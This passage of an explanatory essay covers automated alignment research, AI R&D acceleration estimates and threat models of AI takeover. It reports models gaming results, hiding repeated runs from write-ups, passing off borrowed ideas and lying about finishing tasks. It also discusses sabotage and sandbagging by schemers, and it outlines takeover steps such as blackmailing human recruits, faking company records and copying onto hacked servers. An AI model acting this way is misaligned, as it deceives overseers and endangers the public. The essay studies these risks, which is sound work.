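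The researchers also did not test whether the fixes last when a company goes on training its model to do useful tasks, as companies usually do. They did not measure every ability that a fix might damage, either.

### Which parts of the work is AI taking over?

In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought divides alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research improves people's understanding of what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

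The April experiment and most of the August one were empirical research. In August, Anthropic also tested direct alignment work by having Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early, only partly aligned version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

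That comparison favours the agent, because the production procedure has to deal with far more than ten failures and the early version had already received some alignment training. The agent was also optimising its score on Petri in this trial, whereas the main experiment used Petri as an independent test. Still, 60 hours of mostly unsupervised work by a weaker model produced results close to the released model's on the failures the researchers measured.

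People did the conceptual work in both experiments. They decided that a small model teaching a larger one was a fair stand-in for people supervising superintelligence, and they chose the ten failures and the tests for each. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work, even though researchers usually do it alongside their experiments, because it is easy to imagine AI taking over the experiments but not the benchmark design. He expects empirical alignment research to be automated anyway, since it takes nearly the same skills as capabilities research. So he sees little need to speed up that automation, and more need for people to work out which numbers the agents should try to improve.

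The models' poor results when METR asked them to design new evaluations point the same way.

### Why checking decides how far AI can help

Developers who can tell good research from bad can use that judgment to train AI, or keep adjusting the system until its work improves. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith expects that when developers can't judge the research, even systems with no hidden aims will cause problems. An AI may appeal to its reviewers' biases, cheat, or submit work that nobody knows how to evaluate.

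How hard research is to check depends on what kind it is. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" work, researchers check whether a score improved, as in both of Anthropic's experiments. In "normal science" there may be no single score, but researchers can test a claim against data, run another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about a claim. This kind includes philosophy, forecasts about the distant future and parts of safety research, such as deciding which threats to prepare for or whether a collection of evidence shows that a system is safe.

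Carlsmith divides ideas by how people check them, regardless of how original they are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science under his division because it made testable predictions. People have generally judged such work well but have often failed to settle philosophical disputes.

A lot of alignment research is normal science. One of Carlsmith's examples is the finding that a model becomes notably misaligned after training on insecure code. Other researchers can test this by repeating the training. Such work is in some ways easier than biology, because experiments on AI models run at computer speed and researchers can inspect every part of the model.

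People also judge research partly by who did it. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because most people couldn't make one up. A superintelligence could, so the same alibi from one would be much weaker evidence. Researchers usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to get things right. They know less about what an AI is trying to do, so they have to check the work itself more carefully.

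AI can help with the checking. It can break a large question into smaller ones, or two AI systems can argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Researchers call such techniques scalable oversight, and nobody knows how difficult a question they can handle. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of people with no training in physics could judge new work in string theory, even with AI systems debating it. But his plan only requires the techniques to work on research at the level of top human experts, which is much easier to judge than a superintelligence's work.

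The experimental work could help with the conceptual work, because researchers can test checking methods on questions whose answers they already know. They could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether reviewers with AI help find them. For predictions, they could ask an AI trained only on older data about events that have since happened. If AI can run thousands of experiments like these, people may learn which methods to trust before they need them for questions with no known answer. But a method that works on string theory may not work for judging whether a new AI system is safe.

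### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this weak point could be fatal even if no AI is trying to sabotage anything. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps assess the next. At every step, people and AI have to combine their research into an overall estimate of how likely the new system is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. If the estimate is wrong but looks convincing, people will deploy a misaligned system and believe it is safe.

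Two parts of safety research are especially hard to check. Researchers can't put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they must rely on safer tests and judge how well the results predict real behaviour. They also have to combine evidence from many studies that may share the same flaw.

Ten tests that share a flaw can be much weaker evidence of safety than ten independent ones. Suppose a scheming system has a 30% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption about how AI systems work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and a schemer passes every test if it is false. The chance of passing all ten is then at least 10%. Treating the tests as independent would understate that chance by a factor of more than ten thousand,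 even if each paper were careful and honest about its own uncertainty.

Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why it may be worse with AI. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model share its blind spots, and they can produce so much research that reviewers have to rush. AI also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a secret test of whether a model is scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model. AI's arguments may eventually become too strange for people to follow.

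Current models already behave worse when a task is very hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of cases. People can usually catch this at present. Researchers could measure whether people miss more errors in AI research than in human research, and Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would help, such as having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another looks for them.

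Other fields survive bad judgement because researchers can correct their mistakes when later results reveal them. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because the event that reveals it could be the catastrophe they were trying to prevent. This is Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try, applied here to an honest research programme that believes it has already succeeded.

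The argument is most convincing for the final decision to deploy a system. It is less worrying for the many smaller results that lead up to that decision, because researchers can repeat them on weaker models without much danger. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call their task comparatively safe because they use benchmarks chosen in advance to judge whether a fix works. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that the judge was an objective benchmark and "not a fallible human". They later dropped that phrase, which was sensible because people chose the benchmarks and could have made mistakes.

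### Do other sciences have the same problem?

If poor checking of AI's work holds back automated safety research, it should hold back other automated research too. Models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that capabilities research depends on, and a company that asks AI for a plan to build better AI may get one tailored to please the company by agreeing with its mistaken ideas. Drug companies will also want to know whether a cancer treatment proposed by AI is any good. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this because companies can make a lot of money by solving the problem, and the solutions should carry over to experimental alignment research.

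He also sees limits to it. If a mistake in capabilities research wastes a training run, the company can try again, but a mistake in the case for deploying a dangerous system may be impossible to undo. The solutions might also come too late, because companies may automate capabilities research first and get to biology only when their AI is much more capable and more likely to scheme. Other sciences may never need to solve the hardest part, because they can rely more on experiments than safety research can.

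I find the comparison more reassuring for experimental alignment research than for research that ends in a judgement about whether to go ahead.

### Deliberate sabotage

An AI's success in other sciences is not a reliable guide to the quality of its safety research if the AI is a schemer. A schemer has a reason to sabotage research that could expose it or change its aims, but no particular reason to sabotage cancer research. Developers who see it succeed in other fields might wrongly conclude that its safety research is equally good.

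Deliberate sabotage is also harder to find than honest error. Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's code. A review that catches innocent bugs, and even bugs from someone who only wants a good performance rating, may miss bugs from an employee who wants the company to fail, because that employee can choose ones that will stay hidden for months. Biologists and physicists built their good record without facing many saboteurs, so it is weak evidence of how well scientists would cope with them.

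Even perfect checking would not be enough, because a schemer could hold back its best ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. A reviewer can reject a bad paper but can't tell from a mediocre one whether the AI could have written something better. Training can help when people can score the work, since the AI has to do well to score well. It helps much less when they can't, so conceptual research is both harder to check and more exposed to sandbagging. If developers had to use schemers at all, Carlsmith would be more hopeful about getting safe experimental work from them than safe conceptual work.

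### Can today's models help with later systems?

Developers might avoid much of this by continuing to use models they already have reason to trust. Carlsmith, who doubts that current models are schemers, adds that such systems needn't have long-term goals of their own to be useful. For example, an AI can run a series of experiments without having a goal for the research programme as a whole.

Today's models are also easier to monitor. Bowkis and colleagues note that these models often write down their bad intentions or deceive people in obvious ways. A developer could keep using such a model after building a more capable one, and have it monitor its successor, search the successor's training data for problems or help train it. In the trial with Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model substantially reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in a stronger one, which is early evidence that this can work.

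But the two models were almost equally capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Nobody knows how far ahead the stronger model can get before the weaker one stops being useful. For this reason, the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine relies on keeping each step small, but it still requires every generation to judge its successor correctly. An older model can keep running tests that people have already designed, but it may not recognise a kind of failure that first appears in a more capable system.

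## Will faster capabilities research use up the time?

Older models can help check newer ones only if people have time to run the checks before the next model arrives. That time seems to be shrinking. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of help from its own AI. At double the pace, safety researchers have half as long between models, but they can use the same AI, so they won't necessarily get only half as much done.

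### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees. It also reviewed internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and computing power used for training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

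The main measurement comes from METR, which used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Since then, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That figure depends heavily on the method of analysis. METR's alternative versions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. The models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the tests. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3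 or 3. How far the speed-up extends to messier work is uncertain.

Outsiders could easily have missed the change. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone fit another story, in which Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. That story stops working once the scores of unreleased models are on the chart. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.)

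METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that means it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It thinks factors other than AI had more to do with the start of the speed-up in late 2025. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

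Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI are also missing. She works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the unredacted version.

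So outsiders can judge part of the case for a doubling, but they have to trust METR about what caused it and whether it will continue. METR has earned some of that trust by criticising the redactions, because it could lose access to companies for doing so. Still, it says much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations, and another evaluator with the same files might have reached a different number.

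### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute, and because researchers find better algorithms and architectures that get more out of the same compute. Anthropic has sometimes called these discoveries "compute multipliers". A method that gets the same result from half the compute is a multiplier of two. Cotra treats capability as the product of the two:

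effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. AI help with research speeds up only the multipliers. Suppose the multipliers and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, the multipliers have to contribute three, or three times their old rate. If the multipliers used to contribute two units and training compute one, doubling the total from three to six requires the multipliers to contribute five, or 2.5 times their old rate. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3. She widens it to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

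Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so faster researchers don't find multipliers proportionally faster. Here Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function. If L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments, then

rate of discovery ∝ L^a × C^(1−a)

With an exponent of a, a 1% increase in labour raises the rate of discovery by about a%, however much labour and compute there already is. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally, so a is one half and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. If the compute for experiments stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which is how she gets an uplift of 4 to 9.

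That range describes the start of the speed-up. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work. At the old pace, hiring and extra compute roughly made up for this. At a faster pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but their number grows no faster than before, so the uplift from AI must keep rising just to hold progress at its new rate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rate of discovery has doubled and that each year's worth of discovery at the old pace makes the next year's worth 20% harder. Over one calendar year the work gets 44% harder (1.2 × 1.2), while hiring and new compute cover only 20%. To maintain the doubled rate, AI has to supply another factor of 1.2, which takes 1.44 times the labour because of the square root. An uplift that began the year at 4 therefore has to reach nearly 6 by the end. Cotra does not claim to know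 the real rate, but guesses that after several months of faster progress Anthropic now needs an uplift of about 10.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. The match is weak support, though, because people are guessing at their own productivity and her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

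A tenfold uplift is also a more extreme claim than it sounds. Giving each researcher nine assistants wouldn't achieve it, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a researcher who lives through ten days for every ordinary day and does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and left the rest at its old speed, the researcher would be ten times as fast. If it left a fifth of the work at the old speed, no improvement in the other four-fifths could raise the uplift above fivefold.

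Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, had made a similar conversion in April. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Cotra's formula gives 1.5 to 1.7 for the same speed-up, using the two illustrative splits above, so the methods roughly agree. The estimate of the labour speed-up itself has changed since April, when Greenblatt thought a fourfold speed-up very unlikely and put the real figure at about 1.55.

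### Faster researchers or more experiments?

Cotra's calculation assumes that experimental compute keeps growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that when a company's researchers become faster, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because otherwise their ideas would wait to be tested. METR's confident statement was about training compute, which has a separate budget from experimental compute.

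Tadepalli uses a version of Greenblatt's formula, with labour raised to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If both double, the rate of discovery also doubles, since 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. The researchers would then need an uplift of only two, rather than four. Allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. This argument starts from what Anthropic would want to do. The figures that could show what the company actually did may be among those it removed.

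The cause of the speed-up greatly affects what safety researchers can do during the window, though not how long the window lasts. Safety researchers can use the same models as capabilities researchers, but they get more compute only if someone gives it to them.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the window would last 24 months at the old pace of capabilities research. At double that pace, AI would pass through the same range of capability in 12 months.

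Suppose also that safety progress grows with the square root of labour uplift, as the discovery of compute multipliers does in Cotra's model. If u is the uplift in safety research, then the amount of safety progress in the window, measured in months of work at the old pace, is

12 × √u

With a tenfold uplift, safety researchers make about 38 months' worth of progress in the 12 months, so they end up well ahead even though the window is half as long. With a twofold uplift, they make about 17 months' worth, nearly a third less than they would have made otherwise. They break even at a fourfold uplift, because the square root of four is two, which offsets the doubled pace.

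The result depends heavily on the square root. Safety research may gain less from labour than the square root implies, because it has to wait for experiments or for people to check results. The last column of the table represents this by using a fourth root instead.

| Labour uplift in safety research | Months' worth of progress, square root | Months' worth of progress, fourth root |
|---|---|---|
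| None | 12 | 12 |
| 2 times | 17 | 14 |
| 4 times | 24 | 17 |
| 10 times | 38 | 21 |

With the fourth root, even a tenfold uplift doesn't make up for the lost time, and breaking even takes a sixteenfold one.

Fourfold is also the bottom of Cotra's starting range for capabilities researchers. On her assumptions, safety researchers who get the same uplift should make at least as much progress in the shortened time as they would have made without AI. They would usually make more, because AI labour speeds up all of their progress but only the part of capabilities progress that comes from better methods. The faster pace hurts safety mainly if capabilities researchers get more uplift, or if the extra speed comes from compute that safety researchers don't get.

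Some safety measures take time, however good the researchers' tools are. Governments have to negotiate and pass laws, and hospitals and power companies have to install security updates. If faster capabilities research halves the time available, it may also halve how much of this work gets done.

### Why capabilities research may benefit first

Capabilities researchers often have a clear score to improve, such as a model's accuracy or the cost of training it. An agent can try a hundred changes overnight and keep the ones that improve the score. Parts of safety research work this way too, as Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers show, but somebody first has to find a score worth improving. Cotton-Barratt suspects that recognising which directions are safe also takes some philosophical competence, which capabilities research probably doesn't need.

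Companies also have more reason to spend on capabilities than on safety, because better models bring in customers. A safety team could therefore have the same AI tools as everyone else and still fall behind for lack of compute. In the worked example, a tenfold uplift with only half the experimental compute would yield about 27 months of safety progress instead of 38.

It is hard to find out how companies divide their compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things companies should report, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. METR had planned an assessment that would check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

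In an October 2025 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely more on AI as it improves. None of the companies had committed to moving a particular share of its AI labour into safety at the critical time. Cotra also described a dilemma that limits how much the companies can gain from AI. Checking everything the AI does slows it down, but checking less may give it the power to take over.

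### When does safety cost the most?

Cotton-Barratt calls the extra investment needed to keep AI safe a "safety tax", and argues that it rises and then falls as AI becomes more capable. He expects the tax to be fairly low when AI is about as smart as people, because such systems would struggle to build an independent base of power or run a leading AI project of their own. They might hide inside an existing company and steer its work, but the company could look for them and would have far more force.

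He also expects the tax to be low for very strong superintelligence, because by then researchers, with a lot of AI help, may have worked out a general theory of how to supervise systems smarter than themselves, or how to build minds that are safe by design and need little supervision. The tax would peak at mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems are dangerous enough to need very good safety measures but nobody has had much practice at aligning them.

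Automation could be most uneven at the same stage. While AI is weaker than this, every field still depends on people, so no field can get far ahead of the others. Once AI can automate all kinds of research, progress in each field depends mostly on how much compute people give it. In between, AI might do some kinds of research at superhuman speed and still be poor at others. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that this could favour safety as easily as capabilities, but he thinks capabilities research is more likely to get ahead because it has clear scores. He suspects this advantage will fade when AI understands a field well enough for its own judgement to replace a simple score.

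Cotton-Barratt holds these views tentatively, and two steps in the argument look doubtful. One is that AI around the human level has few ways to cause a catastrophe, which many safety researchers dispute. The other is that AI will become good enough at philosophical questions in time, even though their answers are hard to check.

If Cotton-Barratt is right about the peak, most of the window comes before it, while the safety tax is still rising. Developers who used the time only to make current models behave well could do excellent work and still be unprepared for the years, or weeks, when the tax is highest. He would use part of the time to prepare governments and companies to bear a high tax later, and to speed up the uses of AI that would help them do so.

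### How short could the window be?

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the time between AI automating AI research and uncontrollably powerful superintelligence might be a year or less. The window for AI to speed up safety research before it becomes dangerous could start earlier than that period, since AI may greatly help safety research before it automates AI research. The window may also end earlier, because AI might be able to overpower people before it becomes that powerful.

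METR's finding has made Cotra more worried. If the capabilities loop keeps compounding, progress will accelerate beyond double the old pace. She writes that simply extrapolating this compounding implies superintelligence within a year, sooner than most outside forecasters had projected. In the worked example, a pace that starts at double and doubles again every six months would produce 24 months of old-pace progress in about seven and a half months.

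AI's ability to do research is only one factor in whether the loop keeps accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The METR report convinced Davidson that the first stage is much stronger than expected, and that full automation of AI research will come sooner.

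Limited compute could slow the second stage. Researchers who think ten times as fast still have to wait for their experiments, and some experiments need a large share of a company's chips. Davidson thinks the doubling disproves the strictest view, that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. But it provides little evidence about what happens at five or ten times the old pace. Some algorithms may also be useful only at a larger scale, so researchers could not discover them without bigger computers. Davidson therefore updated only slightly on this stage and thinks a runaway acceleration is far from inevitable.

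*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This weakens the case for relying on compute limits to slow AI development. But Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, and a year without an obvious limit doesn't establish that AI will keep speeding up AI research all the way to superintelligence.

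### What AI could not do alone

Some of the best evidence against an imminent runaway comes from Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether AI could invent a training method as good as one people had recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. It is used in post-training, when developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text.

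Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. They had to do the whole job, from thinking of an idea to running the experiments and deciding what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier work. After the researchers adjusted for the slower training and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

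Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also presented borrowed ideas as new.

Newer models did better, but they probably knew the answer already. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but never mentioned SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 could not match the published result even when Epoch gave it the text of the original paper. Evidently, the models had trouble making the method work even when they knew about it.

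METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". This is compatible with a doubling at Anthropic, because AI can speed people up a great deal by writing code and running experiments while they choose the ideas and notice when something has gone wrong. For a loop to keep accelerating without people, AI would have to do those parts too, because the work left to people eventually limits the pace.

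However, Epoch tested only one invention, and AI companies now have stronger models. Owen and Bye also stress how fast the models are improving. Their result is good evidence that AI research was not fully automated in the autumn of 2026, but not that full automation will take many years.

The inflated write-ups are a problem for safety research even if the models soon get better at inventing things. Epoch's researchers had a published human result for comparison, and they still had to go through each submission to find out what the models had really achieved. Safety researchers often have no such result, so checking will take them longer, and faster capabilities research leaves them less time to do it.

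## Can AI that is no smarter than people still cause a catastrophe?

The time safety researchers have also depends on how capable AI must be to overpower people. Cotton-Barratt expects AI about as smart as people to have few ways of doing so. If he is right, developers can use human-level systems for safety research without fully trusting them.

AI systems no smarter than a person might still cause a catastrophe if there were enough of them, or if one of them were extraordinarily good at a single dangerous thing. "Human-level" AI is also unlikely to be at the human level in most of what it does.

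### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky set out the argument from numbers in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues that the danger doesn't depend on the usual stories about superintelligence, though he doesn't dismiss them. His calculation uses figures from an earlier report by Cotra on the computing power needed to train and run human-level AI.

Suppose a company trains one AI system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing power that went into training could then run the system for

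10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years, enough for the company to run 300 million copies for a year each.

That workforce would be more than a thousand times the size of Google's, more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

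The number of copies depends only on how much computing power training takes relative to running a copy, and both figures are guesses. If training took a tenth as much, or running a copy took ten times as much, there would be 30 million. Karnofsky chose figures to fit AI arriving around 2036, and says the report's central estimates would give more copies.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a later estimate from October 2025, starts from real hardware and arrives at about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A person thinks through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on METR's tasks, GPT-5 needed far more tokens than that to do a day's human work, which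 lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. The 7 million figure combines the two methods.

Those workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do, so they could not have replaced 7 million people. Still, one company had enough hardware in 2025 to run millions of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects computing clusters to be able to run millions of copies of an AI at superhuman speed by about 2027, and compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, as Fortune (2026) reported.

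### From company servers to a headquarters

Karnofsky asks how a large population of hostile AI systems might keep people from switching off the servers it runs on. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it.

In his scenario, a catastrophe becomes possible mostly because people deploy AI so widely. AI is profitable, so companies put it into offices, factories, vehicles and perhaps weapons. The systems mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity to act together. Occasionally somebody catches one stealing or lying, but people keep using AI.

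To go further, the systems need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. They might use deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment after the takeover to recruit people who would rent the servers and buy the property in their own names. Or they might use security holes in the company that runs them to fake its records, so that they appear to be doing their jobs while they use its servers for themselves. If AI already operated a lot of military equipment, it might be able to defend some territory openly, or make a deal with a government for protection.

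The systems could use a headquarters to make money, design weapons and help manufacture robots with hidden back doors. Karnofsky compares the systems in the later stages to a small country that can do enough damage to make others hesitate to attack it. Governments might know that the systems were breaking laws but not how large the threat was.

Keeping human-level AI scarce might not prevent a catastrophe, because it would leave a great deal of computing power that AI wasn't using. A single escaped system could copy itself onto hacked servers, recruit a few helpers and rent more servers. To an outsider, the operation might look like a trading firm that spends a lot on computing.

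Criminals already rent servers under false names and spies blackmail officials, so few of the early steps require more than human ability. Doing all of them for months without exposing the plan is much harder. The AI systems would also depend on human industry for chips and electricity, at least at first. Karnofsky calls the scenario speculative and offers it as an example of how AI might avoid shutdown.

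### Would there be enough copies?

Since Karnofsky wrote, companies have found that models do better on hard problems if they think for longer, which makes each answer more expensive. Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if this raises running costs a hundredfold, the chips used to train a model can run only a hundredth as many copies. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they replaced, in which case they couldn't earn the profits to rent more hardware.

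*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a blog post from January 2025, argues that the cost of running advanced models makes Karnofsky's scenario much less plausible. At the time, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 for a single hard task at its highest setting. The post predicted that advanced models would cost about a thousand times more to run than people had assumed, which would reduce the number of copies in the scenario to 300,000.

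The blogger Gwern replied in the comments that high running costs don't last. A company can use an expensive model's best answers to train the next model, which learns to reach them with much less reasoning. A September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in under two years and a thousandfold one in under three.

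By the time hundreds of millions of copies of human-level AI existed, the best systems would probably be smarter than people.

The delay could be very valuable for safety, though, because if human-level AI is expensive at first, it may be useful for some time before it is numerous. A few thousand copies of a top researcher would transform a field as small as alignment, but they would have none of the advantage in numbers that Karnofsky describes. Ord similarly argues that researchers could study such systems before the systems had transformed society.

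### One dangerous skill

An AI system might not need large numbers or all-round ability to cause a catastrophe. People worry about superintelligence because it would have whatever abilities a takeover requires. In the post *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) suggests that a system with those abilities might be just as dangerous even if it were bad at most other things. Sotala calls them "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on hacking, biological warfare and social manipulation. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter by Sotala that the post summarises, argues that these capabilities could appear at any stage from narrow AI to superintelligence.

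How capable an AI system would have to be depends on what it is trying to do. Sotala borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination, and adds "major strategic advantage" for one large enough to cause a global catastrophe, meaning ten million deaths or more. An AI that could kill fifty million people by releasing an engineered virus, but would then face intact governments and armies, would have a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

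An AI could gain a decisive advantage without killing anyone. In one of Sotala's scenarios, an AI officially only advises Google on strategy. Its advice is so good that the company keeps following it, until Google dominates the world and code written by the AI is quietly sabotaging everyone else's AI projects. Nobody has to release this AI from confinement. In other cases, developers might free an AI on purpose, for profit, because they believe AI deserves freedom, or because they are dying and have nothing to lose.

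A system with only a major advantage might still attack. Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one of them waits, the more likely it is that the other moves first. Let p be a system's chance of success now, q its chance if it gets to finish preparing, and r the chance that a rival acts before then. If the system cares only about winning, it does better to attack now when

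p > (1 − r) × q

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of winning if it attacks now and would have a 50% chance later, but a rival is 95% likely to move first. Waiting cuts its chance to 2.5%, so it attacks now, even though it expects to lose. Sotala calls a world full of such systems "the wars of the desperate AIs". People would eventually contain each of them, but some would do catastrophic damage first.

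This argument's weak point is its assumption that one skill is enough. An AI that could design a virus would still need somebody to make and release it, so it would have to hire, trick or threaten people without being detected. Great skill at hacking or persuasion seems closer to being enough on its own, because a hacker can steal money and access, and a persuader can get people to do the rest.

If Sotala is right, AI could become dangerous before it becomes helpful. The systems in Karnofsky's scenario can do anything a remote worker can do, so they could do safety research, but an AI that was brilliant at hacking and had poor scientific judgment could not do much of it. An attack by a system with only a major advantage would not close Carlsmith's window, but the damage could still ruin the plan. Sotala expects a catastrophe on that scale to make cooperation and long-term planning harder,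 and the next out-of-control system could then do more harm.

### What "human-level" hides

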